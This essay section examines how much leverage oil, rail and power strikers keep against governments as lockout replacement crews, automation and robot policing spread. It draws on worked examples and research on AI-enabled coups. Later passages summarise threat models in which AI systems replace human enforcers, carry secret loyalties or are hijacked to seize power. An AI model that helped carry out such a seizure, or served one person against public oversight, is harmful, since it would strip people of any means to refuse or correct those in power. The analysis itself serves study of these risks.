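As of December 2026, no comparative study appears to estimate the effect of energy and transport workers on the fall of governments separately from that of other strikers. The most relevant recent work covers unions in general. *Labor Unions Are Not the "Bulwark of Democracy"* (Ahlquist and Ntounias, 2026) examined 11 cases since 2000 in which elected governments undermined democracy, including Hungary, Turkey, India and the United States. It used ratings by country experts, usually about ten for each country and year, and found no case in which a majority of them identified unions as major opponents of the government. In Poland and Mexico, a majority named unions as supporters. Solidarity, which had helped to end Communist rule, backed Poland's Law and Justice party as it weakened the courts.

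This is a useful warning, but the experts were rating "urban working classes, including labor unions" as a single group, and their answers seem to shift with the party in power. Strikers also have no obvious day to act when an elected government erodes democracy slowly. Ahlquist and Ntounias point out that South Korea's union confederation called a general strike within hours of President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in December 2024. Germany's union federation helped defeat the Kapp Putsch in 1920, but in 1933 it declared itself neutral and joined a Nazi workers' parade. Stormtroopers seized its offices the next day.

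In *Worker-led dissent in the age of austerity*, Bailey (2023) distinguishes transport workers from others. He traced more than 150 British disputes between 2010 and 2019 and found that ordinary national disputes led by the main unions were not usually enough to win, while campaigns in transport were among those that succeeded. But none of these workers was trying to bring down a government.

A better study would be difficult because there are few cases. Only some of the 106 nonviolent campaigns involved a serious stoppage in oil, rail, coal or power. Dividing those by industry and by what the army did may leave only two or three campaigns in each group, too few to learn much from a regression.

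### Did coal give workers more power than oil?

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), Timothy Mitchell argues that the ability to cut off coal supplies helped workers win the vote, legal unions and welfare. By the late nineteenth century, European cities depended on coal from a few coalfields, which travelled along a small number of railways and canals. Miners worked underground in small groups with little supervision, which made them unusually independent. When they struck together with railwaymen and dockers, they could cut off a country's energy.

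Mitchell argues that the shift from coal to oil weakened workers. Oil needs fewer workers to produce the same energy, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines do much of the work that railwaymen and stokers did for coal. Tankers can also change course at sea, so buyers can replace oil from a blocked port with oil from somewhere else. Mitchell adds that American officials encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken its coal miners.

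Britain's experience fits this well. The miners won in 1974, when oil was scarce and expensive, and lost in 1985, after power stations had replaced much of the missing coal with oil.

Iran is a much harder case for the theory. Its oil moved through fixed pipelines to a few refineries and to the terminal at Kharg Island, and its route became flexible only once it was aboard a tanker. A few strikers in the right place could therefore hold it up before it was loaded. The oil workers worked above ground, watched by managers and the secret police, but they still went on strike in 1978 and stopped most of the country's output.

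The two countries are easier to reconcile if we consider whether the government the strikers were trying to hurt imported or exported oil. A government that imports oil can buy from another supplier, as Mitchell says, though it may have to pay far more. The Shah could not sell another country's oil to pay his soldiers, and he had trouble importing enough fuel to heat Iranian homes. Oil therefore weakened workers in importing countries but gave great leverage to workers in exporting ones. Mitchell's book is mostly about importing countries, where his theory is much more convincing.

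His point about numbers does apply to exporters, but differently. A small workforce can stop a lot of oil, but it is also cheaper to buy off and easier to screen for loyalty. During the 2021 strikes, Iran's government promised permanent staff better pay and referred contract workers back to their contractors, and the oil kept flowing.

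## How far oil, rail and power can now run without the strikers

A company or government that can't buy off the few people who run a plant may still be able to replace them. In March 2026 BP locked about 800 workers out of the largest refinery in the American Midwest and kept it running without them. The dispute was over a contract, but it was also a test of how well others can do strategic workers' jobs.

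### Who can stop a plant at once

In a refinery, control-room operators adjust temperatures, pressures and flows from screens, while outside operators walk round the units, open valves and check pumps. If both groups leave and nobody takes over, managers have to start shutting units down within hours. Grid dispatchers decide which power stations start, stop or change their output. Automatic controls correct small imbalances between supply and demand in seconds, but dispatchers have to handle large failures.

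Trains stop even sooner when drivers or signallers walk out. When signallers and other British railway staff struck on three days in June 2022, managers who had trained as signallers kept about half the network open for 11 hours a day. Only about a fifth of the usual trains ran.

Strikes by fitters, inspectors and the people who order spare parts usually take longer to affect output. Important pumps tend to have a spare beside them, so output falls only when the spare also fails. A corroding pipe may last months after a missed inspection. But the timing also depends on luck, and the maintenance workers' strike at Abadan in December 1978 stopped production within two days.

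### What a replacement crew needs

A post staffed day and night needs 168 hours of work a week. Four people can cover it by working 42 hours each, but holidays, sickness and training usually raise the number to five. A control room with ten posts therefore needs about 50 people. Twenty managers could cover it by working 12-hour shifts every day, but they would soon be too tired to work safely.

The replacements also have to know the site. Two refineries may have the same type of unit but different pipework, alarms and temporary repairs. An American nuclear power station with one working reactor must have at least four licensed operators on duty, two of them senior. Each licence covers only the station named on it, so experienced operators from another station could not legally take over. A government could suspend that rule in an emergency, but the newcomers still wouldn't know the plant.

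Replacement workers also need access to the control systems, which takes accounts, passwords and sometimes help from the firm that wrote the software. Willing staff can hand all this over in a few days, but strikers may refuse, so an employer who expects a strike trains a replacement crew beforehand.

### Refineries that ran without their workers

In a lockout, the employer keeps workers out until they accept its terms. ExxonMobil locked 650 workers out of its refinery and lubricants plant in Beaumont, Texas, on 1 May 2021, after their union warned that it might strike. The refinery could process about 369,000 barrels a day. According to Hart Energy, an industry news service, engineers, managers and supervisors kept it running. Bloomberg News' *Exxon Seeks to Keep Refinery Running in Lockout as Summer Nears* (2021) also mentions trained temporary employees and contractors.

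After ten months the workers accepted ExxonMobil's offer by 214 votes to 133, according to Inspectioneering's *Texas Oil Refinery Workers Ratify Exxon Labor Contract Offer* (2022). Seniority had decided a quarter of job assignments, but the new contract let the company decide them all.

The lockout also changed who worked at the refinery. A fifth of the locked-out workers had left by the time it ended, and people who had worked there as contractors during the lockout took their places, according to Reuters' *ExxonMobil's Lockout of Texas Refinery Workers Ruled Legal* (2024). Internal documents show that managers expected the new mix of staff to help them in future talks. The union would find it harder to stop work next time, because some of its potential members had already kept the refinery running during the lockout.

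BP's refinery at Whiting, Indiana, is larger, with a capacity of 440,000 barrels a day. The company gave two days' notice of the lockout, which began on 19 March 2026. It sent the maintenance staff home a day before the others, according to Reuters' *BP locks out union workers at its Midwest refinery* (2026). BP employees took over operations after more than 80,000 hours of training in the previous year, the refinery's manager said in Chemical Processing's *Union Leaders Criticize BP's Lockout of Over 800 Workers at Indiana Refinery* (2026). Two members of Congress put staffing during the lockout at about 450 in a letter, according to the Office of Congressman Frank J. Mrvan's *Northwest Indiana congressman calls on BP to end lockout at Whiting Refinery* (2026). If those 450 people shared the training equally, each had about 180 hours, or between four and five working weeks.

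A month into the lockout, BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, was still operating, according to Reuters' *BP lockout at Indiana refinery stretches into second month* (2026). BP's later results don't report Whiting separately, but they do give the availability of all its refineries, roughly the share of their capacity that was fit to run. energy-pedia's *BP announces Q2 2026 results* (2026) puts availability at 96.3% in the first quarter, which was nearly over when the lockout began, and 94.7% in the second. BP's refining business had more planned maintenance in the second quarter, and an outside event disrupted Whiting in April. Availability rose to 96.5% in the third quarter, according to AlphaSense's *BP PLC Earnings*.

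Whiting's capacity equals about 30% of the oil that BP's refineries processed in the second quarter. A long shutdown there would have sharply lowered the average, so the replacement crew probably kept most of the refinery working for at least six months.

It is harder to tell whether they ran it as safely. The union said BP was gambling with the community's safety. BP as a whole had more process safety events in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, including more of the most serious ones, but it did not link them to Whiting. The regular workers had accidents too, including a fire in October 2025 that shut several units at Whiting and kept the refinery from returning to normal until late November, according to Reuters' *BP’s Whiting Refinery Back to Full Operations* (2025).

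The lockout put more strain on the workers than on BP. Lazare (2026) reports in *Locked-Out Refinery Workers Say BP Is Trying to ‘Starve Us,’ Crush Union* that they had no equivalent of strike pay, only an assistance fund. About 800 were still locked out after 218 days, according to *BP Whiting lockout reaches 218 days* (Buganski, 2026). A month later, an Indiana judge's ruling meant that nearly 700 might have to repay unemployment benefits, according to *Locked-out BP workers could owe thousands in unemployment benefits* (Buganski, 2026).

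Even large refineries now employ few people in these jobs. The October 2026 dispute at Phillips 66's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, the largest on the East Coast, involved only 385 process and mechanical workers. They objected to new rules on training and qualifications, among other things, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Phillips 66 workers in Linden authorize strike as contract deadline nears* (2026). The company locked them out, then reached a tentative agreement with them, CBS News' *New Jersey oil refinery, locked-out union workers reach tentative deal* reports.

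### Why a national strike is harder to replace

BP and ExxonMobil chose when to take over, so they could train replacements for months and hand over units that were running. ExxonMobil argued that the shutdowns and restarts a strike might cause were too dangerous to risk, Hart Energy reports. After a sudden walkout, a replacement crew may have to restart a cold refinery, one of the most dangerous jobs in the industry.

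Most other people also kept working. Bloomberg Law's *BP’s Whiting Refinery USW Workers Authorize Potential Strike* (2026) reports that union members are only about a quarter of the people usually stationed at Whiting. ExxonMobil and BP could send staff from elsewhere, and power companies, pipeline crews and parts suppliers kept working. But in a national strike against a government, every refinery may need a replacement crew at once, and the contractors may be on strike too. Venezuela's government took about ten weeks to restore even a third of normal output in 2002–03.

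Replacement workers have been important to the outcome of strikes for as long as good records exist. *Pitting the Working Class against Itself* (Isaac, McKane and Jacobs, 2022) covers more than 4,500 American strikes from 1881 to 1886. Strikers won at least some of their demands in 53% of them. Employers used replacements in about 40%, and whether they did so predicted the outcome better than anything else in the study, including how many workers joined the strike and whether a union backed it. Isolated mining regions had fewer replacements, possibly because it cost too much to bring them in.

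Some of that relationship may exist because employers look for replacements when strikers are easy to replace, and such strikers are in a weak position even if no one replaces them. The police also made a difference. In New York they clubbed strikers and escorted replacements to work, while in Chicago the mayor had them let strikers and their neighbours argue with the replacements. Control room workers today need more training than most workers did in the 1880s, but even a government that has trained a replacement crew still needs enforcers to get it past the strikers.

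### Driverless trains and unstaffed plants

The mining company Rio Tinto routinely runs driverless trains on its private iron ore railway in Western Australia. On the first loaded run, in July 2018, a train carried about 28,000 tonnes of ore some 280 km to port while controllers monitored it from Perth, about 1,500 km away. The railway is much easier to automate than a busy public network because it carries mostly one cargo and has no passenger trains.

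People still supervise the trains, maintain the track, signals and locomotives, and deal with breakdowns. In May 2024 one of the trains hit stationary wagons and derailed, and crews had to clear the line. A drivers' strike would now do little to stop ore shipments. A strike by the controllers in Perth could disrupt them far more, though their employer might find it easier to put managers into one city office than into hundreds of locomotives.

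Electricity companies have run hydroelectric stations from distant control rooms for decades, and they run most wind and solar farms that way. Technicians visit to inspect and repair the equipment. If the control room's staff walk out, managers can often send people to run the larger stations from their local panels, but this takes time and skilled staff. Coal-fired stations need more people on site to handle coal and ash and clear blockages. A country that gets most of its power from dams and wind could therefore manage longer without station staff than one that burns coal.

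Offshore, the Norwegian company Equinor opened its Oseberg H platform in 2018 without living quarters or a helicopter deck. Operators run it from the field's main platform, and Equinor designed it to need only one or two maintenance visits a year. Oseberg H has no crew to walk out, but the main platform's crew could still stop its oil. In 2019 Aker BP moved the control room of its Ivar Aasen platform to Trondheim, on the mainland, but kept a crew on board.

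Software has also begun to do some of the control-room operators' work. In 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa had an AI system control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention, and the plant's owner later adopted the system for regular use. But it controlled only one column, and a refinery has many units that affect each other.

### Robots that inspect and robots that repair

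Robots already do some routine inspection at refineries, power stations and substations. Four-legged robots walk fixed routes, read gauges and look for hot spots or gas leaks, and crawlers measure the thickness of pipes and tank walls. People usually repair the faults that the robots find.

Repair is less automated. Chinese grid companies use robots to connect cables on live power lines, with a crew to position and supervise them. In 2024 the railway company JR West began using a large two-armed robot on overhead lines in Japan. An operator controls it from a cab on the same vehicle. These machines make the work safer and let fewer people do it, but a strike by their operators would stop them.

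Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a humanoid robot picking and packing car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That was a proof of concept in a tidy factory where similar parts arrive repeatedly. A fitter replacing a pump seal has to isolate the pump, drain it, loosen corroded bolts and notice if something else is wrong. If such a job had 20 steps and a robot got each one right 96% of the time, it would finish without a mistake only about 44% of the time. Robots can retry failed steps and are improving fast, so such errors will not hold them back forever. But as of December 2026, no company appears to rely on robots for most repairs at a refinery or power station.

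### How long 100 people could run a plant for 600

An invented refinery shows why this matters. It normally employs 600 people:

- 200 operators, who fill 40 posts with five people for each;
- 200 fitters;
- 200 others, such as engineers, planners, laboratory staff and storekeepers.

All the workers strike, and the government sends in 100 people. They run the refinery with 20 posts by combining jobs. Each post takes four people, so 80 of them are operators and the other 20 are fitters.

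The refinery develops 50 faults a week. Four fitters can repair one fault a week between them, so the usual 200 keep up, while the 20 replacements repair five. Because it has spare pumps and other reserves, the refinery can keep going until it has 450 unrepaired faults. The time it can run is then

weeks = 450 / (50 − repairs per week)

This has the same form as the endurance formula, with working equipment in place of fuel. The refinery runs normally for ten weeks, and then managers have to start closing it.

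| Replacement fitters | Repairs a week | How long the refinery can run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10 weeks |
| 100 | 25 | 18 weeks |
| 160 | 40 | 45 weeks |
| 200 | 50 | No limit from repairs |

These numbers are invented, and real faults vary in severity. One cracked pipe could close the refinery on the first day, while hundreds of broken lamps would do no harm. Replacements may also cause faults, as the Iranian navy's technicians did in 1978. But the example may help explain how Whiting kept running for so long. If the other three-quarters of its usual workforce included many maintenance contractors, BP's situation may have been much closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

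It also shows why a government might misjudge its position. Output is normal for the first nine weeks, so ministers can report that the strike has failed. The backlog is invisible from outside, and the strikers, who know the plant, may have a better idea than ministers of when the plant will fail.

### Fewer people with more leverage each

Suppose the refinery's owner then automates its control room and needs 40 operators instead of 200. If the refinery's output is worth $6 million a day, daily output per operator rises from $30,000 to $150,000. Forty people can also agree on a strike more easily than 200, and they need a much smaller strike fund.

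But 40 people are also easier to buy off or screen than 200, and the owner can afford to train another 40 as a reserve. Automation therefore raises each operator's leverage only while the operators are hard to replace. If there is a trained reserve, the 40 may have less leverage than the original 200 had, because no owner could have afforded to keep 200 spare operators.

Some of their leverage also passes to the fitters. If software could run the whole refinery but people still did the repairs, a strike by all the workers would take weeks or months to begin to hurt. If robots could do 40 of the 50 weekly repairs, the refinery would run for 45 weeks, and few strikers could afford to wait that long.

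Strikers lose all their leverage once machines and replacement workers can keep the plant going indefinitely. The machines and replacements would have to run it in emergencies as well as on ordinary days, restart it after a shutdown, and repair everything, including the robots, as fast as it breaks. Fuel and spare parts would also have to keep arriving. If a foreign company makes the parts or maintains the software, the government depends on that company and its staff for these instead of on its own workers.

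## If machines do the policing and industry still needs people

Every government that used force against one of these strikes relied on people who could refuse. They mostly obeyed, but in Havana in 1933, Caracas in 1958 and Tehran in 1979 they stopped obeying, and the government fell within about a day. Suppose machines did nearly all the surveillance, policing and fighting, and carried out whatever a handful of people ordered, but refineries, railways and power stations still needed thousands of trained staff. Could those staff still make a government give way by stopping work?

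Machines may well replace riot police before they replace fitters. A camera can do some police work, such as recognising faces, but repairs involve physical tasks such as loosening corroded bolts. A ruler who fears a mutiny will also pay more for obedient police than an oil company would pay to do without its repair crews.

### Why some writers expect strikes to stop working

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, but that advanced AI could replace them all with systems loyal to one person. The report was published by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. It argues that rivalry between armies would speed this up. A plotter would not need the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other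 units from intervening. Strikes against the new ruler "might be rendered ineffective", because AI workers could take the strikers' places.

That last step requires much more than robot soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors assume AI that surpasses the best human experts, and robots that can replace manual workers as well as troops. They cite an estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025 and might cost less than $1 after mass production. But they accept that robots will need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

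*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of influence that needs no coup. At present a government recruits its police and soldiers from the population, which limits how much harm it can do to that population, and the recruits can refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both restraints. But Kulveit and his co-authors also expect AI to do most other work, and they say unions would lose leverage because employers would have an alternative to union members. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalls, or is faster in policing than in pipe repair, a government could have obedient machines and still depend on its refinery workers for years.

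Some writers reach a similar conclusion from military history. They argue that rulers had to share power with ordinary men once armies needed masses of them with guns, and that robot soldiers would remove that need. Critics point out that pikemen, archers and gunners had ended the dominance of armoured cavalry by about 1500, but democracy did not follow for centuries. They also argue that no number of robots can secure a mine among people determined to wreck it, unless the government is prepared to kill those people or drive them out. The usual reply is that a government whose robots dig the ore and build more robots doesn't need to win anyone over. This again assumes that industry is automated, and a government that still needs people to dig the ore would lose its miners by driving them out.

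### Automated force in late 2026

No government has an army or police force like this yet. Ukraine has probably gone furthest in using robots on the ground. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that its ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 missions at the front by 20 August 2026. In one brigade, about 95% of their tasks were carrying supplies or evacuating casualties, and only 2% were combat. In July, though, an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it engaged targets. Small Wars Journal describes a single robot, of a type that costs between $10,000 and $30,000, holding a position that infantry would otherwise have had to defend.

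People control almost all of these machines remotely. The head of a robotics company estimated that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that ground robots keep their operators out of danger but do not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs. Bidochko adds that each extra drone generally needs another operator.

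The machines also don't last long. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* that ground robots near Kupiansk used to survive 12 to 15 missions and now last three or four. Police robots would last longer, because strikers do not have explosive drones and minefields. But police work is harder in other ways, since a machine would have to search a crowded workshop, tell an organiser from a bystander, and take someone away alive.

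Police robots cannot yet make arrests on their own. In May 2026 the Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 robots on traffic duty. They can spot an e-bike rider without a helmet and politely warn them, but they have no guns and cannot arrest anyone, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). Human officers still enforce the rules (Popa, 2026, *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*). *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes other Chinese robots that recognise a wanted person and follow them until officers arrive, and some that can knock a suspect down or fire a net. An analyst writing for DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, expects robots to start arresting dissidents directly.

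The United States plans to combine its scattered drone programmes in an Autonomous Warfare Command. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets October 2027 as the target for it to begin operating, though Congress must authorise it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo also sets a date for guidance to the armed services on robotics career fields, so the Pentagon evidently expects to need many people to run its machines.

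A government would need far fewer operators if each one could supervise many machines. Suppose it needs 10,000 armed machines on duty day and night to hold its capital and main industrial sites. With one operator per machine and five people to cover each post, it would need 50,000 operators, nearly as many as an ordinary garrison. If one person could supervise ten machines, it would need 5,000, and at 100 machines each it would need 500. A ruler could choose 500 people individually, pay them very well and threaten their families.

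Even remote control could make refusals rarer, because an operator in another city would not have to face people in person. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building. Tokson recounts that an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and, when he pointed it at her, asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed away.

### What a strike could still do to the government

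A strike by tanker loaders or field workers would still stop export income, because armed machines don't pump or load oil. But the government might feel the loss later. Unpaid soldiers may mutiny, while machines need parts and software but no wages. The state would have to buy many of these from foreign suppliers, who would probably demand payment in advance if they thought the government was about to fall. Lost revenue was already slow to bring governments down, and a smaller military payroll would make their reserves last longer.

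Forethought and Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, because neither depends much on its citizens' taxes. But the data centres that generate this revenue use a great deal of electricity, so a strike by power workers could reduce tax revenue as well as cause blackouts, unless the data centres have their own generators or are abroad.

A strike could still deprive the government's forces of energy. Cameras, phone masts and charging points depend on the grid once their batteries run down. The machines also need working communications and people to repair them.

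Power cuts and halted trains would still show people how many others had stopped obeying. But the authorities might arrest the organisers before the strike began. According to Tokson, early evidence suggests that fewer people protest after security agencies acquire AI surveillance. In Gdańsk in 1980, four people knew the date of the strike in advance. A strike like that would be much harder to prepare if software could detect a change in who meets whom.

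Surveillance makes mistakes, however, and they can disrupt production when the suspects run a refinery. Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that a government has to choose between false alarms and missed threats. Imagine 10,000 oil and power workers, 50 of whom are secretly planning a strike. A system that catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else will find 45 organisers and 199 innocent people. If the police arrest all 244, the plants lose trained staff, and friends of the innocent workers know they did nothing. A stricter setting might catch half the organisers and flag only 0.2% of the others. The police would then wrongly arrest about 20 people, but 25 organisers would still be free, enough to start a strike.

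If machines did the policing, the government's enforcers would no longer change sides. But *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) emphasises that until automation is nearly complete, people still carry out some of the steps between surveillance and arrest, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. Ministers and generals can also desert a ruler, but a general who resigns has much less to offer the opposition if his battalions are machines that obey the ruler.

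The machines might not obey the ruler either. Forethought warns that a developer could build in a secret loyalty to somebody else, or that hackers could seize many systems at once if they shared the same flaws. It also recommends building military AI that sometimes refuses orders, even when a leader insists they are legal, and dividing control so that nobody can direct enough machines to stage a coup. If elected governments did this in advance, something like a soldier's refusal could survive, but a dictator buying riot robots would be very unlikely to ask for these safeguards.

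### Fuel for the security forces alone

Under the endurance formula, S / (D − R), strikers are in a much worse position if D covers only what the security forces use. Suppose an automated force in the invented country with 6 million barrels of finished fuel needs 30,000 barrels a day for vehicles and aircraft, plus 50 megawatts of electricity for cameras, computers and chargers.

With the power stations on strike, diesel generators would have to supply the 50 megawatts. They burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, or 300,000 litres a day, which is only about 1,900 barrels. The whole force would therefore use about 32,000 barrels a day. The table assumes that replacement crews produce nothing. Its last column shows what happens if strikers at the depots block the government's access to 90% of the stock.

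| Who gets the fuel | Barrels a day | Endurance with 6 million barrels | Endurance with 600,000 barrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All essential users, with human forces | 250,000 | 24 days | 2 days |
| Human army and police only | 60,000 | 100 days | 10 days |
| Automated force only | 32,000 | 188 days | 19 days |

Nobody has run an automated force, so one might use more fuel than this, but the comparison with civilian needs is unlikely to change much. A government that cares only about its machines needs about an eighth as much fuel as the country's essential services, and one small refinery with a replacement crew could make it. To stop the security forces, strikers would have to hold the depots or close every refinery, and by then their neighbours would have gone without fuel for months.

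The machines themselves can run out as well. Suppose the government owns 15,000 and needs 10,000 on duty, so it has 5,000 to spare. If 125 fail every day and technicians repair or replace P of them, then

endurance = 5,000 / (125 − P)

With no repairs, the government has enough machines for 40 days. With 100 repairs a day it has enough for 200 days, and with 125 it never runs out. If each repair takes one technician two days, making 125 repairs a day requires 250 technicians at work every day. Their workshop would be as important to the government as any refinery, and a strike there would start to have an effect sooner than a strike at the oil wells. But a government can vet 250 people far more easily than it can vet an army.

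### Can a government force skilled people to work?

A robot can march an operator to a control room as easily as a soldier can, but making the operator do the job well is harder. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that punishment is good at extracting effort but bad at extracting care. An overseer can more easily see whether a prisoner is digging than whether an electrician has tightened a connection properly, and fear may make the electrician do it worse.

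When the army ordered Uruguay's refinery workers back to the controls in 1973, some worked slowly. Deliberate carelessness is harder to detect than slow work. If a refinery normally develops 50 faults a week, chance alone will move the weekly number by about seven in either direction, so workers who cause five extra faults a week will not stand out. After 20 weeks the total will be about 1,100 instead of 1,000, which is too many to blame on chance, but managers will still have to work out who caused the extra faults.

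Better monitoring could narrow the search. Software might compare every adjustment an operator makes with what a good operator would have done, but to judge that reliably it would have to be almost capable of doing the job itself. Repair is different, because a camera might be able to detect a badly fitted seal long before any robot could fit one. Monitoring could therefore make fitters easier to coerce well before machines can replace them.

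Punishing workers also deprives industry of people it needs. Venezuela's oil output fell after Hugo Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees, and jailing or executing them would have removed their skills just as completely. The risk is immediate in a power station, because one or two people who know the plant may be able to black out the system, as British officials feared in 1977. If the government shoots one dispatcher, it still has to trust the others with the same switches.

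Even so, coercion has often worked for long enough. Machado's soldiers kept Havana's electricity staff at their posts in August 1933, and Iranian troops had oil output close to normal within about three weeks in November 1978. Skilled prisoners have done difficult work too. The Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he and other jailed engineers designed a successful bomber under guard. They had good reason to do the work well, because success could win their release and Germany was about to invade. A refinery worker who hates the government and expects it to fall soon has fewer reasons to take care.

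Threats to families may be more effective than guards. Myanmar's junta evicted railway strikers' families from state housing in 2021, and North Korea usually keeps close relatives in the country when it sends workers abroad. Workers willing to risk prison may still back down if a strike could cost their children a place at school. Constant surveillance would make such threats more credible, because the authorities could find relatives quickly and stop them from leaving.

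A government also doesn't have to coerce everyone. It can keep a small, well-paid crew for the plants that supply its own forces, much as Iran vets its permanent oil staff. It may have income that domestic strikers can't cut off, much as Myanmar does from offshore gas. And it can let civilians go without. North Korea's rulers kept power through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

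Slow work gives strikers less leverage if the machines policing them need little fuel. If coerced refinery workers cut output by 80%, hospitals and food lorries would be seriously short of fuel, but an automated force that needed only an eighth of normal essential supply would still have enough. The slowdown would hurt the government only if it wanted the rest of the economy to work, whether to pay for imports, compete with foreign armies or keep its richer supporters comfortable. Most governments do want that, but a ruler who expects to be killed on losing power may not care enough to give in.

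### Four combinations of people and machines

| | Industry needs people | Machines run industry |
|---|---|---|
| **People enforce orders** | Strikes can cut fuel and income, and troops may refuse. Iran in 1978–79 is an example. | Strikes do little, but crowds may still win over troops. Sudan in April 2019 is the closest case. |
| **Machines enforce orders** | Strikes can cut fuel and income, but no troops can refuse. Russia in October 1905 and Uruguay in 1973 come closest. | Workers have nothing to withhold, and no troops can refuse. There is no past example. |

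Most soldiers in Russia and Uruguay obeyed orders during the strikes, so the two cases give some idea of what might happen if machines did the policing. The tsar conceded a parliament because he wanted his trains running, but Uruguay's officers waited until the strikers ran out of money.

British ministers in 1972 and Poland's Communists in 1988 made concessions while their police were still obeying, because breaking the strikes would still have left them with shortages or debts. Batista in 1935, Abacha in 1994 and Lukashenko in 2020 also had obedient forces and gave up nothing important. If machines did the policing, a strike could probably still win higher pay, and perhaps an election, from a government that wanted the economy running again, but it would seldom remove a ruler determined to stay.

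Even if industry still needs people, strikers may have less leverage once machines do the policing. In 1905 and 1988, commanders knew their soldiers might refuse orders, which gave strikers part of their leverage. The same worry had shaped Poland's plans for martial law in 1981. With machines, a government would need to worry only about how many it had and whether they worked.

If industry were automated before policing, a government with unstaffed oil fields could pay its soldiers well without needing money from anyone else, but it would still depend on them to shoot, as Bashir did in Sudan. This looks safer for the public than automating policing first, at least against a ruler willing to kill, because a mutiny can end a government in a day, while an oil strike takes months and hurts everyone.

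A government with machine police might not rely on human industrial workers for long. Once it no longer fears mutiny, refineries and power stations are the main places where its subjects can still stop it. It would have good reason to automate them next, or to train reserves and screen the staff until it trusted them. The remaining workers could strike against these changes, but they would be under surveillance. If the government succeeded, only the people who made, owned or repaired the machines could withhold anything it needed, and many of them might live in other countries.
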